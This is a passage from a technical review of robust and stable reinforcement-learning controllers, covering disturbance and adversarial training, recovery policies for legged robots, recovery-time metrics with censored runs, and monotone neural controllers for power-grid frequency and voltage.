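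Ait Si and colleagues' definition allows any continuous controller with adjustable parameters, which includes most neural networks, but they name only linear and polynomial functions as controller types. Saoud and colleagues and Das and colleagues both analyse systems without control inputs, but one could apply their measure to a trained neural controller by treating the whole closed loop as such a system. Hounie and colleagues trained neural networks, but for image classification and federated learning, in which many devices train a model together.

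### Training with random and adversarial disturbances

A simpler way to make a neural controller more resilient is to disturb the system during training without changing the reward or the network architecture. This method neither requires nor provides a certificate. The result depends heavily on the kind of disturbance. In Doyle's example, described earlier, random pushes shrank the stability margin, whereas multiplying the control input by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b enlarged it but reduced performance somewhat.

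Venkataraman and Seiler repeated the training 20 times for each value of b. Without the random factor, the best controller tolerated a phase shift of only 0.33°. They treat b as a setting that the engineer uses to choose how much performance to give up. A system with several inputs can have a different b for each.

For the pole, suppose each run draws a new motor strength between 0.6 and 1.4 times the nominal one. A weak motor raises the cost far more than a strong one, so the gain with the lowest average cost rises from 0.49 to 0.545. This higher gain raises the nominal cost by 1.4%. It lets the loop work with a motor at 37% of its nominal strength instead of 41%, but the strongest motor the loop tolerates falls from 4.5 to 4.0 times the nominal strength. Training on random factors protects against the errors that raise the cost most within the trained range, which may not be the errors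 that occur later.

Random disturbances seldom include the worst case. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) train a second network, the adversary, which applies forces to the simulated robot and earns reward when the controller loses reward. The two networks train in turns, each against the latest version of the other. The disturber mentioned earlier, from *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, has a similar role, but that method combines it with a Lyapunov condition.

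For the pole, the adversary's best strategy is to push steadily in the direction of the lean. Training against it favours the stiff controller, even though that controller tolerates little excess motor force. The adversary's strength also needs a limit. If the motor can push with a force of at most 1 and the adversary with a force of at most ε, no controller can recover from a tilt above 5(1 − ε). At ε = 1 the pole always falls, so the controller has nothing to learn from. Some methods for legged robots instead limit the ratio of the controller's cost to the size of the disturbance.

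A controller that withstands its adversary may still fail under a worse sequence of forces, because the adversary is also a network trained by gradient steps and may have missed that sequence. A verifier would either find such a sequence or prove that none exists.

Training can also start from disturbed states, so that the controller learns about situations a good controller rarely reaches by itself. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains controllers for simulated legged robots whose only task is to stand up and stay stable. Each run lasts at most 250 steps and starts with a random body height and random joint angles, drawn from all or most of the joints' range. Some runs start close to a fall. These starts resemble the moment after a single push and don't teach the controller to resist a continuing force.

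### Separate recovery policies

An engineer can train separate networks for the task and for recovery. In Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues (2021), a third network estimates the risk of violating a safety constraint, and the recovery network takes over when this risk passes a threshold. SafeExplorer, by Daneshmand and colleagues, uses a simpler trigger. The recovery network takes over when the robot's height and tilt are too far from those of upright standing, and the task network resumes control once they are close enough. The permitted distance starts small and grows during training.

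The handover creates a problem for reinforcement learning. An algorithm such as PPO makes actions more probable if they led to high reward, but during a rescue the task network did not choose the actions. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the correct gradient for the combined system simply leaves out those steps:

gradient = average over runs of (return × Σ ∇log π(aₜ|xₜ)),

where the sum covers only the steps at which the task network π was in control. The probability of a run is a product of factors from the physics, the task network and the recovery policy. Only the task network's factors depend on its weights, so the others disappear when one differentiates the logarithm. The practical algorithm adds PPO's usual approximations, which the proof doesn't cover.

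Rescues still affect the task network's training by lowering the return. During training, the robot earns no reward while the recovery policy is in control, and with γ = 0.99 each step of the rescue reduces the value of later rewards by 1%. On one simulated robot, the average rescue took 159 steps, which reduces the value of later rewards by about 80%. Training therefore favors behavior that avoids rescues. The task network also learns to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful rescues.

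Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots: the two-dimensional HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and a model of the Unitree Go1 robot dog. The table shows the average number of falls during training over ten runs. The last two columns show how many times more often the robot fell with PPO alone than with SafeExplorer, first excluding and then including falls while training the recovery policy.

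| Robot | PPO alone | SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy | Reduction | Reduction with all falls counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15.3 | 168 | 255 | 21 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43 | 2.0 |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21 | 2.8 |

The reductions in the last column are more relevant to someone who starts without a recovery policy. Reusing one recovery policy for several tasks would bring those reductions closer to the larger ones. All the results come from simulation, and the training runs would take 44 to 111 hours on real robots.

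SafeExplorer did not reduce the reward, and on the Ant it scored 2,698 to PPO's 259. Its controller still scored 3,124 on the Ant when the recovery policy was switched off after training, so it had learned to work without that policy. On the Go1, the controller scored lower without the recovery policy, which was still in control about 5% of the time at the end of training.

Constrained learning, the main alternative, gave mixed results. Daneshmand and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian (which uses a learned multiplier), with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. On the Ant, CPO fell about as often as SafeExplorer but earned less than half the reward. On the Go1, it averaged 0.96 falls per episode, about 19 times the limit and more than unconstrained PPO. PPO-Lagrangian broke the limit on both robots.

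Training with a recovery policy can lead to more falls than training without one. On the Ant, the recovery policy completed only 70% to 91% of its rescues in one test, compared with 97% to 100% on the other robots. Daneshmand and colleagues tried two simpler ways of handling the data from rescues, one based on Recovery RL and the other on a method for legged robots. With each of them, the Ant fell more than 50,000 times, compared with 37,600 times for PPO without rescues. (The version of Recovery RL lacked the original's risk network and learning algorithm, so this is not evidence against the original.) Versions of SafeExplorer that did not restrict imitation to successful rescues reached the target reward on the Ant in at most two of ten runs, while the full method reached it in all ten.

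On another simulated robot, Walker2D, poor recovery policies caused about three times as many falls as PPO alone and prevented the task network from learning. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a recovery policy catches the robot before using it in training. The table compares falls during training and does not show how hard a push the finished controllers could survive.

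### Measuring recovery time when some runs never recover

Recovery time is harder to measure than it seems, because a robot that falls over has none. Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs*, propose a definition for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They disturb the arm or the object in a randomly chosen half of the runs that reach contact with an object. They shift the gripper by 5 millimetres and 5°, apply a brief force during insertion, or move the object by 3 millimetres before the run starts. They define recovery time as the time from the disturbance until the policy's action is first within 1.5 standard deviations of the undisturbed action at the same phase of the task.

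This definition does not include durability, so an arm that returns for an instant and then drifts away counts as recovered. It also compares actions rather than positions, so a policy that ignores the disturbance and continues its usual movements could count as recovered at once, even if the part is no longer where it should be.

Singh and colleagues treat a run's recovery time as unknown, or censored, if the run fails within 500 milliseconds of the disturbance, if it exceeds its time limit, or if the program that identifies the phase of the task has low confidence for too long. They report the median recovery time of the uncensored runs and a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of runs that have not yet recovered at each moment.

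Excluding failed runs from recovery times can make a weak controller look fast. Suppose two controllers face the same 40 mild pushes and 60 hard ones. Both recover from every mild push in 1 second. After each hard push, the strong controller recovers in 3 seconds, while the weak one fails within half a second. Among the runs that recover, the median time is 3 seconds for the strong controller and 1 second for the weak one.

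The Kaplan–Meier curve doesn't correct this, because it assumes that censored runs would have recovered at the same rate as those still under observation. That is reasonable if a recording stops for an unrelated reason, but a failed run will never recover. After the 60 failures drop out, all 40 remaining runs recover at 1 second, so the curve reaches full recovery at that point. If failures instead count as runs that never recover, the weak controller's curve levels off with 60% of the runs unrecovered, and the controller has no median recovery time.

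Censoring is appropriate for a run that reaches the time limit without recovering, because we know only that recovery would have taken longer. To get a single number, one can average recovery times across all runs, using the time limit for those that have not recovered. With a limit of 5 seconds, the strong controller then averages 2.2 seconds and the weak one 3.4. Chen and colleagues' 2022 definition of recoverability similarly uses a signal's remaining length as its recovery time if the signal never recovers. The average depends on the limit, so it should appear with the limit and the share of runs that recovered.

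Daneshmand and colleagues face a similar problem when they count how often a robot falls before it first reaches a target reward, because some training runs never reach it. They average over the successful runs, but report the number of successes beside each average and add a lower bound that includes the failed runs. Readers can then tell a method that learns with few falls from one that rarely learns.

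## Tests on power grids and walking robots

A recovery test shows what a stability term contributes only if the comparison controller had the same network, data and tuning effort. In the pole example, the requirement a ≤ 0.5 cut recovery from nine steps to five, but lowering the penalty on effort from 10u² to about 1.8u² produces the same controller without a stability term. If researchers tune the stability term carefully and leave the ordinary reward alone, they may mistake the effect of tuning for the effect of the term.

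The comparison controller should also have trained with random disturbances, since these alone can improve recovery. The test needs disturbances that were absent from training, including some hard ones. In tests of the humanoid controller *HWC-Loco* (2025), every method did well under weak impulses, and the differences widened under strong ones. Timing also matters, so *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, where the ranking changed beyond the trained range, randomised the moment of each 0.1-second push so that no policy benefited from a particular posture.

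*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) tested a two-legged robot by pushing it with a stick that measured force, harder each time, until it fell. It then added up the force over time to get the impulse. Force alone is a poor measure of a push, because a long push does more than a short one of equal force. A force of 50 N for 0.1 seconds and one of 25 N for 0.2 seconds both have an impulse of 5 newton-seconds.

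One penalty weight gives only one point on the trade-off between nominal performance and recovery, so a fair test measures both at several weights. It also repeats the training with several random seeds, because two training runs can produce very different controllers, and testing one controller in more scenarios does not show this variation. A fair test also counts every failure. After 500 scenarios without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the 150,000 reactor runs).

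### Why a monotone controller stabilises grid frequency

The frequency of a power grid, nominally 50 or 60 hertz, rises when generators supply more power than consumers use and falls when they supply less. Primary frequency control is the first automatic response to such an imbalance. Solar plants and batteries can take part through their inverters, the electronics that connect them to the grid. Under the usual rule, linear droop, an inverter changes its power in proportion to the frequency deviation.

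Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, replace the straight line with a neural network at each bus, a point where lines, generators and consumers connect. Each network reads only the local frequency deviation ωᵢ and reduces the local power by uᵢ(ωᵢ). The grid follows the swing equation,

Mᵢω̇ᵢ = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where Mᵢ is the inertia at bus i, pᵢ the net power supplied there, Dᵢ the natural damping and θᵢ the phase angle of the voltage. The last term is the power that flows out to neighbouring buses.

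Let ω* be the common frequency deviation at which the grid comes to rest. The Lyapunov function V is essentially an energy, with a kinetic part ½ΣMᵢ(ωᵢ − ω*)² and a potential part that depends on the angles. Power flows between buses only move this energy around, so they cancel in its rate of change:

V̇ = −ΣDᵢ(ωᵢ − ω*)² − Σ(ωᵢ − ω*)(uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*)).

If every uᵢ is monotone (never falling as ωᵢ rises), the two brackets in the last sum never have opposite signs, so the controllers cannot add energy. As with the pendulum at its turning points, V̇ can still be zero for an instant while the grid is away from rest. Cui and colleagues add a small cross term to V that prevents this and lets them prove exponential stability.

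The network is monotone by construction. It sums ReLU units that switch on at successive thresholds, so its output is piecewise linear, and training keeps the slope of each segment non-negative. For example, 2·max(0, ω) + 3·max(0, ω − 0.1) has slope 2 up to 0.1 and slope 5 beyond it. A second set of units covers negative deviations. With enough units, such a network can approximate any bounded, Lipschitz monotone curve through the origin, and it stays monotone when its output is capped at the inverter's power limits.

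The stability proof doesn't depend on the grid's exact inertia or layout, so it still holds if either changes. But the region of attraction stated in the theorem is too large. It includes every state in which the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90°, at any frequency. A large enough frequency difference would push the angle difference past 90°, so the certified region is a sublevel set of V inside this set, as with the boxes discussed earlier.

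The grid also does not necessarily return to its nominal frequency. If demand rises permanently, ω* is the deviation at which the damping and the controllers offset the increase. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) extends the method to integral control, which keeps adjusting the power until the deviation disappears. In this version, the monotone network takes an integral variable as input instead of the momentary frequency.

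### The frequency test

Cui and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated New England grid with 39 buses and ten generators. The objective was to minimize the largest frequency deviation at each bus plus 0.01 times the mean squared control power. They also trained an ordinary network without the monotone structure, using the same number of runs.

Training loss levelled off for both networks and was lower for the monotone one. In the test simulation, however, the ordinary network caused large, unstable oscillations, while the system settled under the monotone network. Cui and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's failure to the limited number of runs used in training. Those runs also lasted only two seconds and used a simpler generator model than the test, which may have contributed.

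Across a range of starting frequencies, some outside the training range, the monotone network's average cost was about 11.4% below that of the best linear droop controller. Part of this gain came from training the network by differentiating through the simulated physics, rather than from its curved response. When the same network was trained with a standard policy-gradient algorithm, its cost was only about 6% below that of linear droop. After a sudden load increase at one bus, the monotone network and linear droop allowed similar frequency deviations, but the network used much less control power.

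The study is weaker as a test of stability because it shows an example of the ordinary network failing but gives no failure rate. The two networks also had different layers and activation functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the monotone constraint.

### Voltage control and its failure rates

Inverters can also correct the local voltage by adjusting reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing net work. Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, introduced a monotone design for this task. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, extended the proof to controllers that act at discrete times. At each step of length ΔT, the vector v of squared voltages follows

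v_next = v − ΔT·X·g(v),

where g(v) is the controllers' response and X depends on the lines. In the linearised model of a grid that branches like a tree, X has only positive eigenvalues. For a single bus with response slope k, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ΔT·X·k. The error therefore shrinks if k is positive and below 2/(ΔT·X). The general condition has the same two parts: every response must increase with voltage, and it must not be too steep for the time step.

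Feng and colleagues note that real inverters update so often that the steepness limit rarely matters. They used one-second steps in their experiments and checked the limit for each trained controller. The proof assumes that inverters can supply any amount of reactive power and covers only buses that have a controller.

The experiments compared the monotone network with a linear controller, also tuned by reinforcement learning, and with a network trained by the same actor-critic algorithm, DDPG, but without the constraint. Both networks were trained starting from random voltage violations. The tests used 500 scenarios on each of four simulated grids, starting with voltages 5% to 15% away from nominal. The table gives the average number of steps until the voltage was back within 5% of nominal.

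| Grid | Linear | Monotone | Unconstrained, all scenarios | Unconstrained, successes only | Unconstrained failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 buses, single-phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 2.3 | about 4% |
| 123 buses, single-phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 73.9 | 29.1 | about 63% |
| 13 buses, three-phase | 19.8 | 14.6 | 73.3 | 5.4 | 66% |
| 123 buses, three-phase | 18.2 | 12.7 | 59.8 | 6.1 | 57.2% |

The monotone network restored the voltage in every scenario. It was 16% to 30% faster than the linear controller and used 18% to 36% less reactive power. On the single-phase 13-bus grid, it also matched a predictive controller that had a linearised model of the grid and could coordinate all the inverters. The monotone network took 0.37 milliseconds per decision, compared with 450 milliseconds for the predictive controller.

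The averages for all scenarios appear to count each failure as 100 steps, the length of the longer tests, so failures do not disappear from the results. (On the three-phase 13-bus grid, the average of 73.3 implies about 72% failures, not 66%.)

When the unconstrained network succeeded, it was faster than the monotone one. Its average excludes its failures, which may explain part of this advantage, but not all of it on the single-phase 13-bus grid. The monotone network's recovery times there had a standard deviation of 2.4 steps, so excluding its slowest 4% of scenarios could lower its average by at most 0.5 steps, to about 4.0. The same calculation leaves part of the advantage unexplained on both three-phase grids, but not on the single-phase 123-bus grid. The guarantee therefore came with slower recovery in the scenarios that the unconstrained network could handle, which Feng and colleagues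 attribute to the monotone network being less flexible.

Other work tries to reduce this loss by allowing a wider range of controllers. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) gives each bus its own steepness limit and chooses the limits to leave as much freedom as possible. This lowered the average cost by about 5% compared with one limit for all buses, and by 18% compared with a linear controller. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) lets controllers exchange measurements and requires the combined response of all the buses to be monotone, which is less strict than requiring a monotone curve at each bus.

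The voltage study is a fairer test than the other grid study. Feng and colleagues used the same algorithm and training disturbances with and without the constraint, and they counted failures. But they repeated the training only three times for their learning curves and did not report failure rates for each run, so a few unlucky runs could have raised the overall rates. They also did not test a weighted stability penalty, so the results do not show whether one would have prevented most failures with smaller drawbacks. The test scenarios resembled those in training, except for one test that used recorded solar and load data and compared the controller only with no control. UCSD's *Stability-constrained Learning* describes a further test on the university's DERConnect testbed, with a real-time simulator in place of the 13-bus grid.

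### CLF-RL: a Lyapunov function in the reward

Nobody has found a condition as simple as monotonicity for walking robots. *CLF-RL* (Li, Olkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a control Lyapunov function only to shape the reward. At every state, some control input makes such a function decrease fast enough. A Unitree G1 humanoid learns to follow a reference walk, which comes either from a simple pendulum model of walking or from offline optimisation with a full model of the body.

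Let η contain the errors in 21 quantities, such as the position of the swinging foot, and in their speeds. The Lyapunov function is V = ηᵀPη, where P comes from an LQR design that treats each of these quantities as directly controllable. The reward at each step has four parts:

- a tracking reward, 10·exp(−V/σ), where σ is a scale factor, which is largest when the robot is exactly on the reference;
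- a decay reward, 2·tanh(−(V̇ + λV)), which is positive when V falls faster than the required rate λ;
- a reward for keeping the standing foot still;
- small penalties on motor effort, abrupt actions and joint positions beyond their limits.

The decay reward distinguishes a robot returning to the reference from one equally far away but moving further off. Li, Olkin and colleagues also describe a clipped version. They list the term as a penalty, but the printed formula has the wrong sign, since it grows when V falls too slowly. After training, the robot needs only the policy network, not V or the reference, so it has no certificate either.

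When V̇ + λV is small, the decay term mostly just puts more weight on accurate tracking. In this range tanh is nearly linear, so the reward is about −2V̇ − 2λV. Over a run, the changes in V largely cancel, as they did in the bonus that Kushwaha and Biron added to their reward, leaving mainly a second penalty on V. A fair comparison would therefore also include a policy with a larger or differently shaped tracking reward.

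The only test that isolates the decay term compares policies with and without it in normal walking. Both policies followed the commanded speed reasonably well and responded similarly to changes in speed, but the policy with the term had less remaining error at steady speed.

In the other tests, the baseline was a policy with a conventional hand-designed reward and no reference walk. Li, Olkin and colleagues show tracking errors as curves, without a table of values:

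- In simulation, they moved the torso's centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres horizontally and 1 centimetre vertically, in 50 random combinations. The speed of the CLF-RL policies varied less than that of the baseline.
- With an extra 8 kilograms on the simulated torso, the CLF-RL policies followed the commanded speed more closely.
- On the real robot, they added a backpack weighing 1.8 or 3.6 kilograms. The policy trained on the full-body reference walked almost as before. The baseline's tracking became much worse, and with the heavier backpack it drifted off the course and hit a table.
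- Outdoors, the policy trained on the full-body reference walked a quarter of a mile over concrete, tiles and gentle slopes without falling.

All the policies trained with the same random masses, friction and sudden changes in body speed, so disturbance training does not explain why CLF-RL did better than the baseline. The reference walk may explain it, because the baseline lacked both the reference and the Lyapunov reward. The study compared policies with and without the decay term only when there was no added disturbance, not when the mass was altered. It is therefore good evidence for the whole method under model error but weak evidence for its Lyapunov part. The study used only one set of weights. It also reports no push test, so it does not measure recovery directly.

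### H-infinity locomotion

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, train a four-legged robot against a second network, the disturber, which reads the robot's state and chooses a force on its body. The cost C is the difference between the highest possible task reward and the reward the robot earns. The disturber maximises the discounted sum of C − η‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the size of the force and η is a constant. It therefore gains only from forces that do a lot of damage for their size. The robot maximises its usual reward under the constraint that, on average,

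C < η‖d‖.

For the proof, Long and colleagues replace the original constraint with a condition on V, the predicted future cost. On average, V must change by less than η‖d‖ − C at each step. V can therefore rise only when the force d is large relative to the cost C, which resembles the Lyapunov condition for input-to-state stability. Over a long run, the changes in V average out to zero, so the condition reduces to the original constraint.

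The lower bound on performance that Long and colleagues describe for a given force cannot hold for every force. A real robot never follows its commands perfectly, so C stays positive even without a push, and the ratio C/‖d‖ grows without limit as the force shrinks. For large forces, the bound may guarantee nothing. In the ordinary walking task, the rewards for the right speed and turning rate add up to at most 1.5 per step. If η were 0.01 per newton, the bound would permit an average cost of 1.5 at a force of 150 N, which is a complete failure to follow commands. The constraint is therefore useful in training, where it applies to the average over the disturber's current forces, but it does not guarantee the finished controller's performance.

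Training against the disturber seems to work better than training with random forces. Long and colleagues trained a conventional baseline with random forces, and training collapsed when the forces could reach 100 N from the start. Training succeeded when this limit rose gradually, but the final policy was still worse than the one trained against the disturber. They suggest that random forces late in training are too easy to withstand, in direction as well as strength. This comparison is stronger than one with an undisturbed baseline, but it does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

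They then tested finished policies in simulation with sudden pushes of 150 N and with attackers trained against them, which make the test harder than random pushes alone. They also compared how well policies for walking on the hind legs resisted collisions. Their method did best in all these evaluations. Each test used 32 runs, so a fall rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and small differences could be chance. Real robots using the learned policies crossed stairs, slopes and greasy surfaces under external forces, and one walked on its hind legs while heavy objects struck it.

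### Why grids allow proofs and walking robots so far do not

The proofs for power grids assume only that the direction of a controller's effect is known. Reducing power at a bus always lowers the frequency there, and adding reactive power always raises the voltage. Engineers know this from the structure of the grid, even without knowing its parameters, and a monotone curve requires no other information. A controller at one bus also never has to move the grid temporarily away from its target to bring it back.

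A walking robot has no such fixed direction. Its motors can move the body only by pushing against the ground, and the right response to a forward push may be a longer step, a faster step or a twist of the torso, depending on which foot is down. Each landing also abruptly changes how fast the robot's parts are moving. *3D Underactuated Bipedal Walking via H-LIP based Gait Synthesis and Stepping Stabilization* (2021) simplifies the problem by considering the robot's state only once per step and treating the difference between the robot and a pendulum model as a bounded error. The error stays bounded if the pushes are bounded, but the paper describes calculating a push's effect on the motion within a step as inherently difficult.

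*Robust Disturbance Rejection for Robotic Bipedal Walking* (2022) goes further, but its controller design relies on strong assumptions about pushes. Each push must be a bounded, constant horizontal force that lasts exactly as long as the robot stands on one foot, and pushes must be more than two steps apart. Bumps from people are unlikely to match this timing.

The grid proofs assume that lines have no losses and that controllers receive measurements without delay. If the voltage reading at a single bus arrives one step late, the steepest stable response is half as steep as it is without the delay, even though the controller is still monotone.

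### How much disturbance training explains

In the voltage study, disturbance training alone was not enough. The unconstrained network also trained from random voltage violations, but it failed in more than half of the scenarios on three of the four grids. The monotone structure accounted for the monotone network's better results, at least with that algorithm and amount of training.

For walking robots, training with disturbances probably explains more of the gains. H-infinity locomotion also trains with disturbances, and its constraint keeps the adversarial training of the two networks stable. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) reports a large gain from a learned policy that adjusts the steps of a conventional controller for a four-legged robot. The policy was trained with pushes from six directions. Averaged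 over a grid of test disturbances, the robot survived in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for the model-based reference controller. The policy's control over where the feet land contributed most to the gain. Because the reference controller did not learn, the comparison does not separate the effect of learning from the effect of training with pushes.

CLF-RL comes closest to a direct test for a humanoid. Li, Olkin and colleagues trained policies with and without the decay term under the same random disturbances. Pushing the robot with increasing force under each policy until it falls would measure how much the decay term adds to recovery.
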